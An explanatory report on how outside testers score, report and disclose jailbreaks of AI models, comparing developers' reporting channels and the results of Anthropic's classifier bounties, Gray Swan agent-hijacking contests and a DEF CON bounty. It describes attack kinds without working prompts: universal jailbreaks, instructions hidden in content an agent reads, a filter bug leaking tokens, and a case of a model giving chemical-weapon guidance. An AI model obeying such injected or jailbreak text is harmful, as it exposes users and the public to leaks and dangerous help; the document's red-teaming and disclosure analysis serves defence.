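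Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of 12 models, from one of six developers, but transfers to every subject and produces the most dangerous output possible, so RT and FD are both 1. It scores about 6.5 on 0DIN's scale. Another jailbreak works on every model and every subject, but its output scores only 0.2 for danger. It scores 7.6, so a developer using this scale would deal with it first. On Anthropic's scale, the first jailbreak would probably rank higher, particularly if the one vulnerable model was also the most capable.

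Even with a single rubric, two graders can disagree about whether a jailbreak "significantly accelerates" an expert. This room for judgment also limits how much Anthropic's floor rule protects testers. The developer can't lower the calculated level, but it can give low scores on the axes used to calculate it. Developers could test their rubrics by having several people grade the same reports separately and publishing how often they agree.

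Software security shows why relying on one number is risky. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades, and both jailbreak scales are modelled on it. Resilient Cyber points out that CVSS scores leave out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. Scoring jailbreaks poses a similar problem, because the same jailbreak matters much more on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

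Resilient Cyber also argues that a scale maintained by the companies it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer that an independent organisation maintain it, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards. The newsletter's author helped to found OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws, so he or she isn't neutral about who should maintain the scale. But the concern is reasonable. When Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, readers had to trust the company's grading, and the statement did not rule out jailbreaks one level below critical.

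Outside graders can reduce this problem if they have enough access. They need the successful prompts, the full answers and specialists to judge those answers. To award the Forum's top score for capability gain, they also need to compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards, which only the developer can provide. FAR.AI can rank public models without the developers' help, but its rankings depend on the attacks it tries. It ran 1,500 attacks, built from over 60 publicly documented techniques, on each of four models and found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got that model to help with cyberattacks.

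Who appoints the grader matters too. Moussouris is highly qualified and Anthropic didn't pay her, but Anthropic chose her, and no other outsider could check her reading of the Amazon report. Several developers could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign graders, perhaps as part of a clearinghouse for reports. The grader's fee should be the same whatever the grade.

Appeals would help testers most in bounties, where the developer grades a report and then has to pay for it. An appeal can work only if the NDA lets the tester show the reviewer the evidence. Appeals would be quicker if the tester had to name the disputed score, such as breadth, and the reviewer looked only at that. Developers will worry about getting many appeals over small sums. They could allow one appeal per report, which is fairer than charging a fee that poorer testers can't afford.

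Developers may need a way to appeal against government orders as well. Anthropic spent more than two weeks negotiating with the administration that had imposed the controls. It had the staff and contacts to do so, but a small developer might not. A panel of technical experts with access to the report could review such an order within a few days, and the government could keep the order in force until the panel finished.

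## Reporting a finding and deciding when to publish

Companies and researchers have spent decades working out how to report software flaws. Jailbreak testers can borrow most of that process, but they often struggle to find someone to report to, which is usually easy in software. They also have to decide when to publish without the usual signal, a patch that everyone agrees has fixed the flaw.

### Six steps from finding to publication

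1. Find the right channel. Look for the developer's security policy, bounty rules and safety contact, and read the exclusions before writing anything. Some findings need two reports. If a jailbroken model discovers a flaw in another company's software, the jailbreak goes to the model's developer and the flaw goes to the software's maker.
2. Send a short, safe report. Give the model and version, how the tester reached it, the date, the kind of harm, the success rate and any plan to publish. Hold back the working prompt and the dangerous answers until a named employee offers a secure way to send them. Never attach sexual images of children, even as evidence.
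3. Agree an embargo. Propose an end date and a definition of a fix, such as a success rate below 1% on an agreed list of requests.
4. Tell the other affected developers, unless an NDA forbids it. Send each one only the evidence from its own model, and give them all the same end date. A developer that announces its fix early may show attackers where to look on the other models.
5. Confirm the fix. Repeat the original attempts, then try rewordings written before the developer made the fix.
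6. Publish no more than the purpose requires. The dates, the kind of harm and the developer's response are enough to hold a developer to account. Full prompts should wait until the fix has held and no other model seems vulnerable. A jailbreak that also works on an open model may never reach that point.

A written report matters even when a finding is urgent. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had to work from a report it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

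Testers should also volunteer details that the forms don't ask for. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers said they need to know the model's version, the product it was used through and the user's location, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to, but only two organisations' forms asked for this.

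Confirming that a jailbreak has been fixed can take hundreds of attempts. If it fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 consecutive failures. A tester who sends 300 suspicious requests may lose the account, so it is sensible to ask the developer first or to give its engineers the prompts to run.

### Where to send a jailbreak

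Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. These were the main routes in late 2026:

| Developer and subject | Route | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber | Open programme on HackerOne | Covers only Fable 5 |
| Anthropic, biology | Private bounty, or a public form for universal jailbreaks | The bounty requires an NDA |
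| Anthropic, other subjects | Email address | No assurance of a useful reply |
| OpenAI, biology | Private bounty | Requires an application and an NDA |
| OpenAI, other subjects | Public safety bounty, or a form for reporting content | The bounty excludes most jailbreaks |
| Google | Feedback button, or a legal complaint form | No way to explain the technique |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Safety email address | An automated reply in the one documented case |
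| Meta | No dedicated route | Its disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic said in June that it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. It also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks, so officials may learn what testers report. Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared let testers remain anonymous, including Anthropic's HackerOne form and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) form.

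Most companies that sell AI products are less prepared than OpenAI or Anthropic. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. They searched bounty platforms, company websites and the wider web for any way to report a flaw, and collected 168 policies. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two researchers separately labelled 100 of the passages and largely agreed, and one of them labelled the rest.

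Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies. Another 40% ran a bounty, about 16% had a formal programme that didn't pay, and the rest offered little more than an email address. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Among the companies that build models, 8% lacked a channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science platforms.

Among the policies that mentioned prompt injection, 71% accepted reports of it. The figure was 90% for model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by studying its answers, and 27% for jailbreaks. Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaks and three of those accepted reports of them, so one company changing its policy would move the figure by nine points. The small number of companies that mentioned jailbreaks, out of 264, may be more telling than the percentage.

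Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Companies seem more willing to accept a flaw when the researcher describes what an attacker gains from it. A tester who tricks an agent into opening another customer's files should therefore begin the report with that access, because the company may reject a report headed "jailbreak" outright.

*Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) is the USENIX Security conference paper on the same study. It covers the same companies and reports the same headline percentages, so it can't show whether companies have improved. The researchers tracked policy changes until August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty and Anthropic opened its cyber channel.

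### Google's case against jailbreak programmes

Google rejects jailbreak disclosure programmes partly because fixes require long-term work. Piao and colleagues quote two other reasons from its policy. A jailbreak "impacts a user's own session", so the person who breaks the model harms nobody else's account, and complete protection "may be completely infeasible".

They also offer a comparison that supports Google's position. A spell-checker will correct the spelling in an abusive letter, and nobody could report that as a bug. On this view, a company should fix flaws that let outsiders attack its users, while its abuse team should handle what users do with a working product.

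The comparison holds for rude or offensive text, but it fails when a model supplies knowledge that the user lacked. Somebody can get instructions for a weapon in their own session and then harm people who have never used the product. Reports can also be useful when a complete fix is impossible, since software makers accept bug reports even though they will never find every bug. If Barton-Cooper and Gleave are right that a few examples can block a whole class of jailbreaks, even a small number of reports would be worth having.

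Google's best argument may be the work of handling reports. AISI and the NCSC welcomed jailbreak bounties in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), but according to Infosecurity Magazine they also warned that sorting and managing the reports could take considerable effort, and that a developer needs good basic security before it starts. Professional Security reports that the advice drew partly on AISI's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. If a company with as many users as Google accepted jailbreak reports from anyone, it might receive a lot of trivial ones, such as screenshots of chatbots swearing.

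But a developer can limit which reports it accepts without refusing them all. The two agencies recommend defining clearly what counts as success, dealing with known weaknesses before launch and giving each report a unique ID so that staff can track and reproduce it. Google could accept only universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects, without promising to pay for them or to fix them completely.

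Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's current reporting options. Users can click a thumbs-down button and label an answer as unsafe, or complete a legal form that warns them Google may take no action. Thousands of clicks may well help Google spot trends, but a tester who has discovered a serious technique has no way to explain it or find out what happened to the report.

### When nobody answers

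In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety email address. The company's bounty rules excluded problems with its models and told people to send them to that address instead. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated response.

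xAI may have read the report and fixed the problem without telling anyone. But Barton-Cooper couldn't know, and neither could anyone deciding whether to trust the model. Established researchers have had similar trouble. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which Boucher and Anderson reported a weakness to several companies that sold language software. Boucher and Anderson received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the weakness at the time.

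Testers should have a timetable for following up if the developer doesn't reply. For an ordinary finding, they could reasonably write again after a week, using a second channel or a contact at the company, and approach an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC after two weeks. After a month, they can send a final notice giving the date and contents of a planned publication. They should not ask for money in the notice, because that could look like extortion.

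A finding about chemical weapons calls for faster action. Two weeks is a long time for a report of such a jailbreak to sit unread, so the tester should contact a government body on the same day as the developer. AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States are sensible places to start. The tester should ask how to send the evidence before sending any.

If the deadline passes, the tester still shouldn't publish the prompt. In August 2026, ten months after the report to xAI, Barton-Cooper and Gleave publicly named the company and described the kind of harm, the evidence it had been sent and the automated reply, but left out the technique. This puts pressure on the company without helping anyone who wants a weapon, although readers have to trust that the jailbreak worked. An independent expert who had seen the evidence could have vouched for it.

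### What a deadline does to a developer

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models embargoes on flaws in ordinary software. In the model, a company chooses when to release a patch, and a public body such as CERT/CC chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. Patching quickly costs the company more, but waiting increases its customers' losses because attackers may find the flaw, and the danger grows once the flaw is public. Since the company bears only part of those losses, it tends to patch later than would be best overall, and a deadline makes that delay more expensive for it.

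This example is simplified and uses invented numbers. Suppose a fix that takes t days costs the developer $2,025,000 / t, so a 90-day fix costs $22,500 and a 45-day fix costs $45,000. While the flaw is secret, the public loses an average of $1,000 a day from attacks. After full publication, it loses $9,000 a day until the fix arrives. The developer bears a quarter of these losses through lost sales and reputation, and picks the fix date that costs it least overall.

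| Flaw becomes public after | Developer fixes it on day | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| 45 days | 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 30 days | 30 | $67,500 | $30,000 | $97,500 |
| 14 days | 30 | $67,500 | $158,000 | $225,500 |
| 0 days | 30 | $67,500 | $270,000 | $337,500 |

With a 45-day deadline, the developer finishes the fix exactly on time, and everyone together is better off than with no deadline. With a 14-day deadline, the developer accepts some bad publicity rather than pay for an even faster fix, so the public is exposed to a published flaw for 16 days. The shorter deadline therefore does more harm than keeping the flaw secret permanently.

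Real companies seem to respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in a 2010 study of software makers that disclosing a flaw made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. In the 2008 model, a longer embargo doesn't always lead the company to produce a better patch.

A tester can announce that a model has a serious jailbreak while revealing almost nothing about how it works, whereas publishing a software flaw often gives attackers a good idea of where to look. The announcement embarrasses the developer but should increase daily losses from attacks only a little. A short deadline is much safer if the tester publishes this kind of notice when it expires, rather than a working prompt.

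A deadline is harder to apply if the tester and the developer haven't agreed what counts as a fix. They may spend the last week of the embargo arguing about whether cutting the attack's success rate from 80% to 10% is enough.

### How soon will somebody else find it?

An embargo protects the public only while nobody hostile finds the same flaw. Suppose that others rediscover it at a constant rate of λ per day. The chance that nobody has done so after T days is e^(−λT), which gives:

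Chance of rediscovery within T days = 1 − e^(−λT)

For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software flaws and the tools that exploited them. They estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of such flaws within a year, which gives a daily rate, λ, of roughly 0.00016. The table compares this with an invented rate of 0.01, about a 1% chance each day.

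| Length of embargo | λ = 0.01 (invented) | RAND's rate for software |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 13% | 0.2% |
| 45 days | 36% | 0.7% |
| 90 days | 59% | 1.4% |
| One year | 97% | 5.7% |

A 90-day embargo is fairly safe at RAND's rate, but at the invented rate somebody else will probably find the flaw before the embargo ends. No measured rate for jailbreaks is known, so nobody can say which column is more accurate.

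The rate may well be higher for jailbreaks than for the flaws RAND studied, because so many people attack a new model as soon as a developer releases it. But the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak of the best-defended models would keep the rate down. RAND's figure may also be out of date for software. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who writes that AI models can now find exploitable flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale.

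Developers could estimate the rediscovery rate, λ, by counting duplicate reports in their bounties. If 100 jailbreaks each went unfixed for 30 days and other testers independently reported 26 of them in that time, λ would be about 0.01 per day. This estimate would cover only people who report what they find, and testers in a bounty may search harder than criminals do, but it would still be better than using a figure from 2017 software.

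A high rate is a good reason for the developer to hurry, but a weaker reason for the tester to publish the prompt. At a λ of 0.01, there is a 41% chance that nobody else has the jailbreak after 90 days. Even if one criminal has it, publishing would give it to all the others. The tester could instead ask the developer for a temporary measure, such as a stricter classifier on the affected subject, while engineers work on a better fix.

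### Full disclosure, coordination and secrecy

The argument for full disclosure is strongest when the people at risk can protect themselves. A business that learns its agent is vulnerable to a prompt injection can disconnect the agent from company email the same day. Keeping quiet for 90 days would protect the developer's reputation but leave the business exposed. But the business may not need the exact wording of the attack, since it can act on a description of the affected product and what the attacker can do.

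The people threatened by a biological weapon have no such remedy. Full disclosure may still make the developer act faster, but the tester would be endangering other people to pressure the developer. Naming the developer and reporting its delay applies some of the same pressure at much less risk.

Permanent secrecy makes sense for the most dangerous prompts, since a blocked jailbreak may be easy to revive. But a policy of keeping all findings secret relies too heavily on nobody else discovering them, and it prevents other developers from checking whether their models have the same weakness. It also removes the publication deadline that might have made the developer that received the report act faster.

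According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), China has since September 2021 barred researchers from publishing details of a software flaw before a fix is available, however long that takes. Researchers also can't share the details with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The rules cover network products, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw under them, so a group with members in China should get legal advice before sending anything to a coordinator abroad.

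Coordinated disclosure aims to give developers time to fix a flaw before the tester publishes it, while still holding them to a deadline. It depends on the developer replying, and Piao and colleagues found that only 65% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws committed the company to respond within a stated time. It also gets harder as more developers take part. If four developers fix a shared weakness in two weeks and a fifth needs three months, the tester has to either leave the first four companies' customers uninformed in the meantime or publish while the fifth company's customers are still exposed.

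The tester can ease this problem by releasing information in stages. They can first publish a short notice naming the developers that have finished their fixes and saying that others remain affected, without identifying them. They can then describe the general kind of weakness when the last developer finishes or the final deadline passes. For most jailbreaks this seems a better default than either extreme, but it takes more of the tester's time, which is unpaid unless a contract covers it.

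### Sending one report to everyone affected

A tester whose jailbreak works on five models may have to complete a separate form for each. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for a shared system with standard flaw reports, developer programmes that have a broad scope and legally protect testers, and a way to pass reports to everyone affected.

FLARE-AI, an open-source tool from many of the same people, is an attempt to build part of this. The tester first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it on purpose and whether it involves sexual material depicting children. If it involves such material, the tool stops the normal process and explains which authorities to contact. Otherwise, the tester fills in between six and 30 fields. The forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed had between seven and 53.

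The tester can download the finished report and send it themselves, or choose recipients from a list that includes dozens of developers, government agencies and coordinators. FLARE-AI sends the report in a format that recipients' computers can sort automatically, and it keeps no copy by default. One option submits the report to CERT/CC's normal process for coordinating fixes. Two of the tool's creators work at CERT/CC, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on early versions.

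There is not yet evidence that FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed faster. Its creators watched security researchers report real flaws with prototypes and fixed the parts that confused them, but left measuring its effect on reporting and repair to future research. The tool also makes it easy to send too much information to too many people. For a dangerous jailbreak, a tester should use it to send a short notice, then share the prompt only with recipients who reply and need it.

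CERT/CC has decades of experience with flaws that affect several companies, and no developer can force it to suppress a report. However, its process developed around software. It would probably need outside specialists to judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen was dangerous, and testers should ask whether it accepts jailbreak reports before they rely on it.

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement helps testers only indirectly. They can ask the first developer to confirm in writing that it has used the agreement to warn the other members. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might well have the same flaw. Some sharing may happen in private, but testers can't count on it.

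In the United States, many people now associate the word "clearinghouse" with Gold Eagle, a government programme that does a different job. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities" and the distribution of patches, but doesn't mention jailbreaks.

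The White House launched Gold Eagle, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, on 14 July. A senior official said one aim was to stop people from wasting effort on the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN). According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), the system takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify go into VINCE, an online platform that Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* attributes to the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent body.

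Experts consulted by Geller for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government had promised too much, but they expected the Gold Eagle clearinghouse to help organisations decide what to repair first. It is mainly useful to jailbreak testers for software flaws that a jailbroken model finds. The legal position still needs checking, because *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (National Law Review, 2026) warned that core protections for companies sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

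Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a separate clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check submitters' identities, grade findings against a common standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help testers publish with credit and pay them from a developer-funded pool. It would also publish figures on how often people jailbreak each model and how long the fixes take, which outsiders can't find out today.

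Such a body would hold working jailbreaks that hostile governments would like to steal. It could reduce the risk by deleting each prompt once the developers had it and keeping only a description, but its graders would still need the full evidence for a while. Developers' money could also weaken its independence, particularly if one company paid most of the budget and could threaten to withdraw.

Notifying governments may be the part developers are least willing to accept. After the suspension of Fable 5, other companies will not want to fund a system that sends officials more jailbreak reports. They might accept it if every report included an independent severity grade and the evidence behind it.

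## Judging whether outside testing makes models safer

Outside testing can make a model safer if testers find flaws that the developer's staff missed and the developer then fixes them. Good fixes make attacks take more time, money or skill. Testing can also give the public an accurate picture of the weaknesses that remain. A test may do well on one of these counts and badly on another. For example, a contest that finds 60,000 flaws does little for users if nobody fixes them.

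Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers provide evidence on all four counts. Anthropic trains these classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

### The private bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-month bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. The company invited 405 of 800 applicants, based on their experience, free time and ethical judgment. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked at least three of those requests. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

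The testers received ten forbidden questions about CBRN weapons and looked for a single technique that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer them all. An AI grader counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as answers from a model without safeguards. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

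None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six with at least half the detail the unprotected model gave. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as that model gave, the best report answered five questions, and the best tester answered six across all of their reports.

This was a good result, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which was too much for a commercial product. A model that refuses so often is harder to jailbreak. The grading was also weak. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mainly exploited the grader, for example with very long answers that earned points through their length.

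The bounty uncovered one flaw that Anthropic's staff had missed. A report that first looked like a universal jailbreak turned out to depend on an error in the software around a classifier. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

Willison wrote on his blog that he was disappointed Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would also have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic did pay for partial success, but Sharma and colleagues argue that building a weapon takes many steps and that an attacker needs help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with the best tester's six out of ten, the chance of getting answers for all of ten independent steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But an attacker who already knows how to do eight of the steps needs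 only two answers and has a 36% chance of getting both. Willison's objection is therefore strongest for attackers who have some training.

### The open challenge of February 2025

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic began letting anyone attack a model protected by its classifiers. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. On the third day, the company introduced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

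According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which the company updated after the challenge, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats. The post also gives 339 as the number who passed the first level, so the participant count may leave out people who didn't pass it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. One of the four, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another participant's jailbreak to be borderline. The other two combined several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 for the two who hadn't won an advertised prize.

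| | Private bounty | Open challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Who could enter | 405 people, by invitation | Anyone |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Questions | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry after grading | Automatic grading throughout |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |
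| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

The two tests probably gave different results partly because Anthropic had changed the classifiers. By February it had an improved version that raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic didn't say outright that the challenge used this version, but it invited people to attack its "new technique", and the improved version also dealt with chemical weapons.

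Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, which a criminal could learn only by following the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and fixed the gaps those users found.

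Chance may also explain some of the difference. One universal jailbreak among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%. If testers in the private bounty had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been a 58% chance that none of the 183 found one. If the rate is calculated per hour instead of per person, that chance is about 28%. The private bounty's result was therefore weak evidence that its classifiers were harder to beat, and the four late successes suggest that a longer challenge would have produced more.

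### Complaints about the challenge

Pliny sat out this challenge, complaining of interface bugs, faulty judging and changing rules, Latent Space reported. Anthropic's figures partly support the complaint about judging. The AI grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and about 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most users resubmitted, and the company regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

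The error rate was low, but the advertised prizes went to whoever finished first, so even a short delay could have cost someone $10,000. Anthropic also changed the terms during the week by adding the prizes, although this helped participants. Its post doesn't address the interface bugs.

Anthropic published much less than the open data Pliny had demanded. It released the winners' names, its grading errors and a general list of the methods that worked. It also planned to use what it learned to improve the classifiers. Anthropic had a good reason not to publish everything, because a full release would have included prompts that drew out detailed answers about chemical weapons. But its decision kept one of the best-known jailbreakers away, so the result showed less about what the strongest attackers could do.

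### What happened when Anthropic improved the classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on further bounties, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Two kinds of attack had got past the older design in testing, partly because one of its classifiers read the model's answers without seeing the questions. Anthropic replaced it with a classifier that reads both together, then reduced the computing power the system needed. Testers attacked each version in turn. The paper counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

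| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Cheaper, two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None in the bounty |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None |

The final version appears to be almost four times as robust as the older design, but this estimate is based on few jailbreaks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer versions combined. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic also changed the protected model, half the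 questions and the rewards.

The improvement didn't come from refusing more requests. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the final version flagged only 0.05% of requests. It needed about one fortieth as much extra computing power as the first version that read questions and answers together.

Getting past the classifiers can also make a model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. When they used two of the attacks that had worked on the older classifiers, it got 49% and 32.3%. Attackers therefore spend time finding a jailbreak and then get worse answers. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy only slightly.

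A footnote in the same paper reports that expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort, which weakens the bounty result for that version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but someone who read only the bounty results would have thought the system had withstood attack.

### Large contests on agents

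In spring 2025, contestants in a contest run by Gray Swan with the UK's AISI made 1.8 million attempts to attack AI models, and about 62,000 succeeded. The organisers' study, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), covers 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. They tried to make it leak private information, take forbidden actions, produce banned content or pursue a goal that broke its rules. An AI judge ruled on each submission, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

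The success rate depends on what one counts:

- About 3.4% of all attempts succeeded. For individual models, the rate ranged from 1.47% to 6.49%, according to Gray Swan.
- The study also gives an average of 12.7%, based on user sessions. The figure was 27.1% for instructions hidden in material the agent read and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.
- Every model eventually failed at every kind of misbehaviour that contestants tried on it, which gives a rate of 100%.

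A developer could accurately advertise the lowest of these figures, and a security company the highest. The 27.1% may be the most useful to a business, because it shows that an agent is much easier to attack through the content it reads than through its chat window.

Attacks that beat the most robust models usually worked on weaker ones too. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou put the share of attacks that carried over between models at 15% to 50%. A report to one developer could therefore help several. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently safer, so buyers can't assume that a newer model will resist attacks better. Some of the models hadn't been released yet, so their developers could make changes before customers used them.

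HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking contest held in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, since developers have long since replaced the models it targeted.

In March 2026, Gray Swan released results from a contest in which participants tried to hijack AI agents without their users noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least sometimes (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped publish the results and considers such contests a unique way to assess how secure AI systems are under attack.

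Gray Swan now repeats this contest regularly. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which the developer Reflection AI published in November 2026, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026, followed by the current $300,000 contest on agent software that companies use. If the organisers kept some scenarios the same in every round, outsiders could check Fredrikson's claim to Kahn that models have become more robust. Fredrikson is in a good position to know, but he also sells testing to the developers.

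### A bounty for flaws at DEF CON

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, organisers invited the public to find flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write in *To Err is AI* that 495 participants submitted 200 reports in two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Participants had to show that the model fell short of its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with ambitious claims. The system logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could report only the failures.

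One participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The judges changed the documentation during the event to rule out this use, but the model would still have given the same advice to anyone who hadn't read the new wording. While processing reports, the judges also discovered that they had set up OLMo's safety filter more permissively than they had realised. When the filter caught a harmful request, it only prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the answer.

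Prizes also affected what participants looked for. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single prompts, and participants began mass-producing jailbreaks to collect them. By the end of the day, the judges had stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks and required proof of a more general failure, which earned $500. The change frustrated one security engineer, but he learned to produce such proof and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments, so they recommend keeping small awards but limiting them.

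### What the figures can't show

Contest targets differ from products. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the organisers of the contest on hidden hijacking switched off most models' ability to reason before answering, to be fair to models that lacked it. Customers may well leave it on. A real service can also close an attacker's account, whereas a contest encourages people to keep trying. But contestants attack simulated companies, and a real company may have connected its agent to something the simulations didn't include.

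The number of attempts also exaggerates how much evidence there is, because one person's attempts tend to resemble one another. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with a single changed word still counted as new. Statisticians adjust for this kind of repetition with a formula. If n is the total number of attempts, m is the number per person and r is the correlation between one person's attempts, then:

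Equivalent number of independent attempts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The contest's 464 participants made 272,000 attempts, or about 586 each. If the correlation between attempts by the same person were only 0.05, a figure invented for illustration, the contest would provide as much evidence as about 9,000 independent attempts. That is still a large test, but a small difference between two models' success rates would be much weaker evidence of a real difference than if all 272,000 attempts were independent.

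A test that finds nothing is especially hard to interpret. The 183 active testers in Anthropic's private bounty weren't a random sample of all capable attackers, because Anthropic chose them and they had agreed to its terms. Even if they had been, their failure to find a universal jailbreak would have been compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 1.6% of such attackers (160 in 10,000) succeeding. The experts who broke the two-stage version from outside the bounty show how much the choice of testers can matter. The same caution applies to the pre-launch bounty in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.

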